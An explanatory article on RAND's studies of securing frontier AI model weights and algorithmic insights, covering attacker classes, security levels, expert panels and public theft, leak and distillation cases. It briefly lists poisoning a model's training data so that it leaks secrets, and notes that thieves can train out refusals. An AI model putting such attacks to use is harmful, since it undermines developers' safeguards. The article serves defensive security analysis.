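# RAND and security researchers on protecting AI model weights and algorithmic insights

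## The two assets and why RAND's 2024 report chose weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has an enormous number of them, and together they determine how the model replies to a prompt. The developer stores them as a file. Anyone who has that file, knows the model's architecture (the fixed structure into which the numbers fit) and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's knowledge. The weights of Anthropic's Claude filled a file of roughly a terabyte when VentureBeat interviewed the company's security chief in 2023.

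An algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to build such models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Its examples include the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. The transformer would have been a major algorithmic secret if Google had kept it to itself. The definition excludes weights, raw training data and whatever the whole field already knows.

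A developer that wants to keep its lead, or to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, has to protect both its model weights and its algorithmic insights, and each needs different protection. The best-known attempt to work out what that would require came from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization with a long history in national security, and it began with weights alone.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

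*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Bradley and Jeff Alstott, is the final version of a study whose interim version appeared the year before. Lahav worked at the security company Pattern Labs and the other five at RAND. The report is written for security teams at companies that build frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, and for policymakers who have to judge what those teams tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies that tied stronger security to more dangerous models, but without specifying the measures. RAND offered a common scale that companies and governments could use to compare their assessments of security, but warned that it was neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

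The scale starts from the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes everything the classes below it can do. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted unchanged in 2026, give rough upper bounds:

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
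| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
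| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These are classes of operation, so one actor can appear in several. The most capable states run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year and reserve OC5 for a few priorities. Nevo compared the two to a country's army and its special operations units when Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. OC3 includes both a criminal syndicate and a disgruntled researcher because, Nevo explained, a company should expect both to get past its first line of defence. The researcher already works behind it, and the syndicate probably has a zero-day, a software flaw the defender does not yet know about. Stopping either one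 costs about the same, and many of the measures overlap.

Each class has a matching weight security level, WSL1 to WSL5. (RAND called these SL1 to SL5 in 2024; the longer label dates from 2026.) A system at WSL1 to WSL4 can likely thwart an operation of the matching class, such as OC3 for WSL3. WSL5 has a weaker standard, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below.

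The lower levels are mostly basic security practices. At WSL1, a company encrypts its weights as best it can and logs who opens them. At WSL2, it stores them only on servers and encrypts them more strongly. The whole relevant development team may still have access, and untracked copies may still exist inside the company's network. RAND did not design WSL2 to stop insiders, and counts them among the biggest risks to a company that goes no further.

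At WSL3, the company keeps a small number of centrally managed copies of the weights, and nobody can read them directly. Researchers work through an interface that makes copying hard, and RAND sketches three designs for it. The first accepts only vetted operations, such as text in and text out. The second lets a researcher run any code next to the weights but limits the output rate, for instance to 400 kilobytes an hour, so that less than 1 percent of the weights' size could leave in a year. The third and most permissive is a room with no outside connection, where the researcher may do anything with the weights but may not bring electronics in or out. At most 100 people may have the rate-limited access, 50 may use the isolated room and 20 may make copies.

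Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that explains the headcount limits. A chief executive might be 98 percent sure of each of 50 employees with full read access. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. With 20 employees, the chance of a leak is still one in three. RAND therefore pairs small numbers with restrictive interfaces, so that a dishonest employee who cannot read the whole file cannot leak it alone.

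At WSL4, hardware enforces the limits instead of software. The weights sit in a physically separate installation, either a single machine or a whole data center, and everything that leaves it passes through equipment that physically caps the output rate, such as a cable with limited capacity. RAND suggests a cap of around 5 percent of the weights' size per year. This cap covers all connections combined, while the 1 percent figure at WSL3 governed only one kind of interface. WSL4 also introduces confidential computing, in which processors decrypt the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip and run only audited code there.

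WSL5 adds near-total isolation. One option is a network with no link to the outside world. Several people review each transfer out of it, and transfers are capped at 50 gigabytes a month. The review matters more than the cap, because 50 gigabytes a month is enough to move 30 percent of a 2-terabyte model in a year. The alternative is a tamperproof device that runs and fine-tunes the model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works on the system alone, and when something breaks, the company accepts the outage rather than connect an outside machine. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 it judged WSL5 out of reach for any company and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

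### Why weights came first

In a short chapter on scope, RAND gave two reasons for choosing weights, one about risk and one about feasibility, which support different conclusions.

The risk argument is based on the cost of making a model compared with the cost of using a stolen one. A developer needs computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements to produce frontier weights. An attacker who steals the finished weights gets the benefit of all three without having to assemble them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief would probably save much more, because those figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

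According to RAND, an attacker who steals the weights needs only two more things to use the model. The first is computing power for inference, or running the finished model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, which are also dated, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for about 15 trillion tokens of output. The second is the model's architecture, which the attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

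Theft also removes the developer's controls. A company can monitor how customers use its model and block those who ask for help with a weapon, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. A thief can also train out the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. Nevo thought it depends on the threat. In a race between countries, the model's age matters, although a theft might still save the thief years. For someone who wants to do harm, a model that is capable enough to help remains useful even after its developer releases a newer one.

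This is a strong argument for guarding weights but a weaker one for ranking them above algorithmic insights, because it only compares stealing a model with building the same model again. It doesn't cover what a rival with plenty of its own chips could do with a stolen method. Later claims that insights are worth more start from that case.

RAND's feasibility argument was that weights, though technically hard to secure, are "a more tractable point of intervention" than the other components, for three reasons. First, weights are large. Those of 2024's frontier models already took up terabytes, and RAND expected them to grow. Second, a company can gather them in a few places. Third, although a deployed model uses its weights constantly, hardly anyone needs to read them in full, which makes the restrictive interfaces of WSL3 possible. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat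 that he spent "almost half of my time" thinking about protecting "that one file", whereas few companies could point to a single file that holds their algorithmic knowledge.

An architecture has none of these advantages. It is far less information, and it can be taken out over a network or in an engineer's memory. Many more people need it for their daily work, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run faster. Developers never had exclusive control of much of their training data, because they scraped it from public sources or bought it from brokers.

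An illustrative calculation shows how much this argument depends on size. In this example, a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, a training recipe written as plain text fills 10 kilobytes, and an attacker inside the network can send out data only as fast as the link allows.

| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes of weights | 10-kilobyte recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | About 23 days | A hundredth of a second |
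| 5 percent of the weights' size per year (WSL4) | 20 years | About 3 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (one WSL3 interface) | About 570 years | 90 seconds |

At one megabyte per second, stealing the weights takes three weeks, which gives a security team time to notice. The recipe is so small that it would be gone before the team could notice. A tighter limit stretches the theft of the weights to centuries, but the recipe still gets out within minutes, so no bandwidth limit that leaves the system usable will protect it.

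Size may protect a model less than its file size suggests, however, because a thief may not need every bit. RAND pointed out that models still work decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and that in designs that divide the model into specialized parts, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advised companies to set their output limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. If a company instead based the WSL4 limit on the full 2 terabytes, a thief who needed only a tenth of the data would finish in two years rather than twenty. RAND conceded that limiting output might no longer be workable if much smaller models became dangerous. A company that sells access to a model also cannot simply keep the weights offline, because customers expect to reach the model at any hour.

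RAND's feasibility argument is that weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights. If so, defenders have good grounds for starting with weights, because the same effort yields more security there. But the insights could still be more valuable than the weights, and nothing in RAND's reasoning about size, copies and interfaces rules that out.

### What the scope left out

RAND writes in its scope chapter that the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code has "a crucial role" in the security of an AI system, but it leaves these assets outside the report's purview. It also excludes sabotage of a model, misuse through the ordinary customer interface and plans for limiting the damage after a theft. Some protections for weights also help protect the omitted assets. Even WSL1 includes access controls on the codebase, and a company that hardens its network against weight theft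 also makes its research notes harder to steal. But a measure such as a cap on output rate, which RAND designed around terabytes of data, does not stop someone from stealing a page of text.

In the August 2024 interview, Rodriguez told Nevo she would have guessed that the codebase, or some especially powerful algorithm, mattered more than the weights. Nevo agreed that weights were not the only thing worth securing, and also named "specific algorithmic insights," code and training data. He told Rodriguez and Harris that his team had decided "to at least start" with weights because they combine so many costly ingredients. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Nevo and colleagues published a follow-up that gave algorithmic insights five security levels of their own, built on top of the levels for weights.

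## What RAND's expert panels concluded about protecting each asset

Both RAND studies rest mainly on expert judgment. In each, the researchers listed the techniques, or attack vectors, that an attacker might use to reach the asset. They asked specialists which classes of attacker could carry out each one, then assembled a set of defences for each class. Neither study had the same panel score both weights and insights, so comparing the results requires first knowing who the experts were and what they were asked.

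### How the two panels worked

For its study of weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts (the study's concluding chapter gives 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organizations and two insider-threat specialists. They scored attack vectors from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation of a given class was to succeed against an average technology company with WSL1 protection. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue with one another.

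Most of these experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND described the final scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. It disregarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. RAND then used the scores in setting the security levels. For example, if a vector scored above 1 for OC3, the defence against it belonged at WSL3 or lower. RAND published the whole table of scores.

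The study of algorithmic insights was smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had 20 participants. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Security engineers and security leaders were the largest groups, with four each. Only one participant is listed under AI research and one under AI safety, which is a weakness because the study had to judge how much security measures would disrupt AI research.

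These participants answered yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. The resulting scores measure something different from the 2024 scores. If eight of ten people answer yes, most agree that the attack is possible, but all eight might still expect it to fail most of the time. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore cannot show which asset is easier to steal.

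Readers cannot check the 2026 scores either. The chapter on attacks refers them to Appendix D for the full results, but Appendix D is about compartmentalization, and no other appendix contains the scores. Readers have only a description of which vectors scored high. In both studies, the experts estimated what attackers could do, and neither study tested a defence.

### From 38 attack vectors to 44

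The 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors and the 2026 report lists 44. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six of the 44 as specific to insights and describe the other 38 as inherited from the earlier report, but only 30 of those appear in the 2024 table, sometimes with slightly different wording. The remaining eight do not, including leaks through AI coding assistants, seduction and the use of front companies. The 2026 table also omits eight vectors from 2024, among them password guessing, deliberate backdoors in security products and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the target model's outputs.

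The six marked vectors are:

- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen in passing

Some of these are less new than their marking suggests. For example, RAND had already included planted microphones and cameras under eavesdropping in 2024. The distribution of the rows is more informative than the totals, which depend on how finely each team divided its categories. The rise from 38 to 44 is therefore weak evidence that insights face more threats.

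| Kind of attack | Vectors in 2024 (weights) | Vectors in 2026 (insights) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional hacking (four categories) | 15 | 10 |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | 5 |
| Surveillance and unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |

The list for insights has fewer entries on breaking into computers than the list for weights, and many more on watching and listening. A hidden camera may record an insight directly from a whiteboard, but it can at most help a thief get weights indirectly, for example by recording a password.

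Experts also agree least about these kinds of attack. Members of the 2024 panel gave similar scores for conventional hacking, but their scores for surveillance, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely. They also agreed more about the abilities of OC1 to OC3 attackers than about those of states. The case that insights are harder to protect therefore relies on judgments that divided the earlier panel.

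### What makes an insight hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that determine how exposed an insight is, including its size and how many people have access to it. A prompting trick fits into a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorize. A small research team can keep some secrets to itself but has to share many techniques with the engineers who apply them.

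Another property is the medium that holds the insight. The same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. The researchers therefore did not try to match each type of insight with its own set of controls. The last property is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Competitors could easily notice and copy the general idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

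Participants gave the highest priority to human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people. An employee who understands a method can simply explain it, whereas stealing weights requires getting a very large file past the company's controls. Employees may also leak a method without realizing it, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. Participants thought that even OC1 amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and take little skill.

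The panel's make-up may have influenced this ranking, since three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence attacks. But the 2024 panel also agreed that insiders were a significant danger to weights. The two cases differ in how much an insider can take unnoticed.

The 2026 paper cites an experiment on shoulder surfing. In 2016 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, reported on trials at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. But any sensitive information counted as a success, and a research method may be harder to pick up at a glance than a password or a customer's name.

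RAND's researchers saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is the attention mechanism central to the transformer, an idea so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding rests on examples and on what participants told the researchers, because they did not measure value and ease of defence across a sample of insights. Still, a few such examples are enough to show that a company cannot protect only its large files, which are easier to guard, and assume that its best ideas are safe.

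### The five insight levels, and one researcher's question

The insight levels build on the weight levels, so ISL3 consists of WSL3 plus further protections. Protecting the weights has to come first, partly because someone who steals them may be able to work out some of the techniques used to create them.

A company can still choose different levels for the two assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of WSL4 with ISL2, which makes sense for a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights. Its researchers would work under much lighter rules than those for the weights. A company couldn't combine ISL4 with WSL2, because ISL4 includes the measures of WSL4. Each insight level demands at least as much as the weight level of the same number by definition, so the evidence that insights are harder to protect has to come from the measures that were added to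 the weight levels to protect them.

Their most important addition is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among separate groups and systems so that one breach exposes only some of them. They illustrate it with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

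With no protection, she asks a colleague for the recipe, and the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. Anyone who breaks into one of those employees' accounts can get the recipe, and the company has no record of who has seen it.

ISL1 adds basic security. The chat system is encrypted and keeps logs, and staff need more than a password to log in. But Dr. Chen, any other employee, or an attacker with one employee's login can still open the training team's files and read the whole recipe.

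At ISL2, the training team shares its files only with people who need them. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. Access depends on managers' judgment, with little technical enforcement. ISL2 also requires security training and a formal procedure for departing staff. According to the authors, these measures cost little for the protection they give.

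At ISL3, the company formalizes this habit. Each team's secrets form a compartment with a codeword, a list of authorized people and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. This raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before. An insider who tried to gather secrets from several compartments would leave a record. The company also screens new hires, monitors staff accounts for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from AI research.

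At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who takes over every server in Dr. Chen's compartment learns nothing about the recipe beyond her summary. Two people have to approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Staff report relationships that might expose them to pressure, accept limits on foreign travel and go through checks when they leave secure rooms. Developers who handle sensitive insights can't use AI coding assistants that run on outside companies' servers.

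At ISL5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary in a separate, shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a physical storage device. Nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments may belong to a second. Staff can no longer work on insights remotely and may have to live on site. An attacker would need a separate operation against each compartment.

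From ISL2 upwards, the story assumes that a summary is enough for Dr. Chen, which may be true because her question is narrow. But she can no longer read the recipe, so she can't notice a mistake in it or see that a method from her own work would improve it. The authors acknowledge that the ban on belonging to two compartments is especially hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

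### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The 2026 participants largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and the need for compartments and measures against insiders, but they disagreed about physical security. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered such measures essential against states.

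Measures that would slow research were also highly controversial. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants on both sides generally agreed that security was needed and that strict security would be expensive. The two sides disagreed about whether the benefit justified the disruption in a particular company. That depends on how much the company's insights are worth, which the study did not try to estimate.

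The panel of experts RAND consulted about weights in 2024 also disagreed. Some thought WSL3 would stop every class of attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They argued heatedly about limits on output rate, which are central to the case that weights are easier to protect. Some called these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others called them ineffective and harmful to it. But the panel overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step. Engineers can improve that technology until it interferes less with research, but they cannot do the same for compartmentalization, because it limits what researchers may know.

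The policy researcher Miles Brundage reaches a similar view from a company's perspective in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He warns that compartmentalization puts fewer "eyeballs" on each research problem. A company could not accept security measures that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He also considers it unworkable to require security clearances for everyone at American frontier companies, because so many of their key people are not citizens. If so, the cleared-personnel rule at ISL5 could force out some of the people who produce a company's insights. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, since a person can remember one and pass it on in a sentence or two. He would concentrate a joint effort by governments and companies on weights, for much the same reasons as RAND. The security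 researcher Lisa Thiergart also considers secrets harder to protect than weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view, that the secrets can be defended. He argues that only dozens of people need the key details of an algorithmic advance, and that trading firms successfully keep comparable secrets. He and Brundage disagree less than they first appear to. Brundage accepts that some algorithmic secrets are worth protecting for a while, and Aschenbrenner's figure covers only the key details, so many more people could know the general idea. Dr. Chen's summary at ISL2 relies on the same distinction between the key details and the general idea.

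But even dozens of people may be too many. Nevo calculated for weights that if 36 employees are each 98 percent reliable, the chance of a leak is about 52 percent. If each is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance is under 4 percent. Restrictive interfaces can make up for imperfect loyalty when the asset is weights, but the people who develop a method have to understand it. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on companies having very reliable people, and he cites the trading firms as evidence that companies can find and keep them. Those firms mainly have to protect their secrets from business rivals, though, and RAND places industrial espionage in OC3. An AI company that aims for ISL4 or ISL5 has to protect its secrets from foreign intelligence services, which can spend years recruiting one of its employees or placing an agent among them.

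## What recorded thefts, leaks and company practice show

Public cases show what a few attackers have done, which adds to expert panels' estimates of attackers' abilities. Five of the best-known cases involve model weights, research discussions, source code and the design of the computers that run AI models.

| Case | What got out | Who took it | How it came to light | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
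| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the first Llama models | Unidentified | The weights appeared online | Anyone could run the models |
| Mistral, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee | The weights appeared online | Anyone could run the model |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Designs for chips, networks and supercomputer software | Engineer Linwei Ding | Google detected the copying | No product |
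| OpenAI, 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | A hacker | Press report in 2024 | None reported |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, according to xAI | Engineer Xuechen Li, according to xAI | Security review after he left | None shown |

### Weights that leaked from shared copies

Meta shared the weights of its first Llama models with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of a company with early access to models from Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak.

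The developers had already given these weights to outsiders, so the leakers did not have to get a huge file past the developers' own defences. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about RAND's argument that weights are easy to guard once a company has gathered them in a few places. They do support the WSL3 rule that a company should keep few copies and manage all of them centrally.

A theft of training data is a better test of whether size protects a file. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, described the breach two weeks later in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes,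 about as much as the hackers took. Copying four terabytes would take more than six weeks at one megabyte per second, but just over an hour at one gigabyte per second. A large file is therefore hard to steal only if the company limits how fast data can leave.

### The Google engineer who copied supercomputer designs

The case with the fullest court history is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He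 moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government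 imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Most of what Ding took falls outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, although officials often describe the case as a theft of AI secrets. The files covered Google's specialized AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count methods for running models more efficiently as insights, including infrastructure improvements, but exclude computing power itself. The chip and network-card designs are therefore hardware secrets, and Toner also classes much of the stolen material as hardware. The software is a borderline case because it contains know-how about training and running large models.

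Ding seems to have gained very little. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that, before sentencing, his lawyers cited Chhabria's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. But the case of one man with a struggling start-up is weak evidence of what a large chip company or a state laboratory could have done with the same documents.

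### The OpenAI intrusion and the xAI lawsuit

The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI is a clearer case of stolen algorithmic insights. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed its latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, and The Star reprinted the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Toner told the Senate that the hacker stole algorithmic secrets, but the public does not know which techniques these included or whether anyone used them.

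This is the only one of the five cases in which an intruder reached know-how but not weights. It fits the view that insights are more exposed than weights, because staff have to discuss methods somewhere but rarely need to post a weight file. The forum resembles the open chat channel in RAND's story about Dr. Chen. However, the hacker may never have tried to reach the weights, so the case is not evidence of how well OpenAI guarded them.

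OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent its board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. If the executives were right about the hacker, someone without a state's resources obtained some of a leading developer's research discussions.

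The xAI case involves much more material. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of the company's first 20 or so engineers, of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. Li resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. It also alleges that he later admitted this in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. Routine security reviews after he left revealed the copying, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*.

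By September 2025, Li had been accused of taking xAI's "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). If he did, the theft included algorithmic insights in RAND's sense, because RAND's definition covers the practical implementation of an idea as well as the idea. Their value is harder to judge. xAI claimed that the stolen secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, but it was suing for their loss and did not identify the techniques in that part of its complaint. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it neither had nor wanted xAI's trade secrets, according to Konduparty (2026).

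### Know-how that moves when people change jobs

A court can order someone to give back files. On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) also barred him from generative-AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. Deleting files does not remove what an engineer remembers after 17 months of working on a model.

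Lin also heard a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to obtain its secrets. She dismissed the first version in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed an amended version for good, reasoning that employers routinely ask applicants about past projects and that a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they did so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

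A new employee still cannot lawfully hand over a former employer's secrets, but can use the skill and general experience gained there, which are often hard to distinguish from secrets. Toner told the Senate that researchers who change jobs frequently carry algorithmic secrets to other companies and countries in their heads. Nobody can carry weights this way, because they are terabytes of numbers. This difference is stronger evidence than any individual theft that insights are harder to contain than weights, because it applies even when everyone obeys the law.

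### Distillation and the US accusations

A rival can also use distillation to copy some of a model's ability from its answers, without taking its weights or the methods used to build it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes four ways to do this. The copied model can write new training examples, explain its reasoning for the rival's weaker model to imitate, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems.

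Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Toner stressed that the technique is not inherently nefarious. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

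On 23 April 2026, the US Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. CNAS considers the evidence strong enough to act on. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the exchanges with Claude contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. CNAS says the volume would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if the three companies divided it. On these estimates, an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times as large, or roughly one order of magnitude.

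The volume also cannot show how much the Chinese models improved. CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a serious strategic mistake if distillation did not help them. It is reasonable to infer that the companies expected a benefit, but this does not measure how much they gained. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do seem closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if they had learned from American models. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had put more effort into the skills that customers pay for.

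Toner, who testified the day before the memorandum, was more cautious about distillation's effect. She said there is strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the only, or even the main, reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly. It can only be one part of a larger training process, she noted, and Chinese researchers also innovate themselves. She warned that focusing narrowly on stopping distillation could divert resources from defending against hacking and insider threats.

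Distillation limits what weight security can achieve, because even WSL5 would not stop a paying customer from training another model on the protected model's answers. But the customer would still have to do that training, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the complete model at once.

### What companies protect in practice

American developers have put much of their security effort into weights, and Toner reported broad agreement that protecting frontier model weights should be their highest priority. The lawsuits give some idea of how they protect everything else.

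xAI told the court that it treats nearly all its developments as trade secrets, including weights, training data, tuning methods and know-how. It listed security training, background checks for people with access to its data, encrypted devices and a certificate that departing employees sign to confirm they have returned everything. RAND's insight levels include similar measures: training and departure procedures at ISL2, and screening of new hires at ISL3. A company suing over trade secrets has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect them, so xAI had every reason to present its security favourably.

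Despite these measures, Li had access to components across xAI's whole technology stack, according to the company's own account. An ISL3 company would have divided that material into compartments, which is difficult for a start-up whose first engineers build everything together. Li also signed the departure certificate a week after the alleged copying, so it could not prevent the loss, though it did strengthen xAI's legal claim against him.

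Access was also in question at Google, a much larger company. Prosecutors treated 105 of Ding's documents as trade secrets, while the defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still convicted him. If the defence was right about access, those documents lacked even the protection of ISL2, under which a team shares files only with people who need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower insight levels. The cases at Google and OpenAI are reasons to be cautious about that claim, although they date from 2022 and 2023 and the companies may have tightened their rules since.

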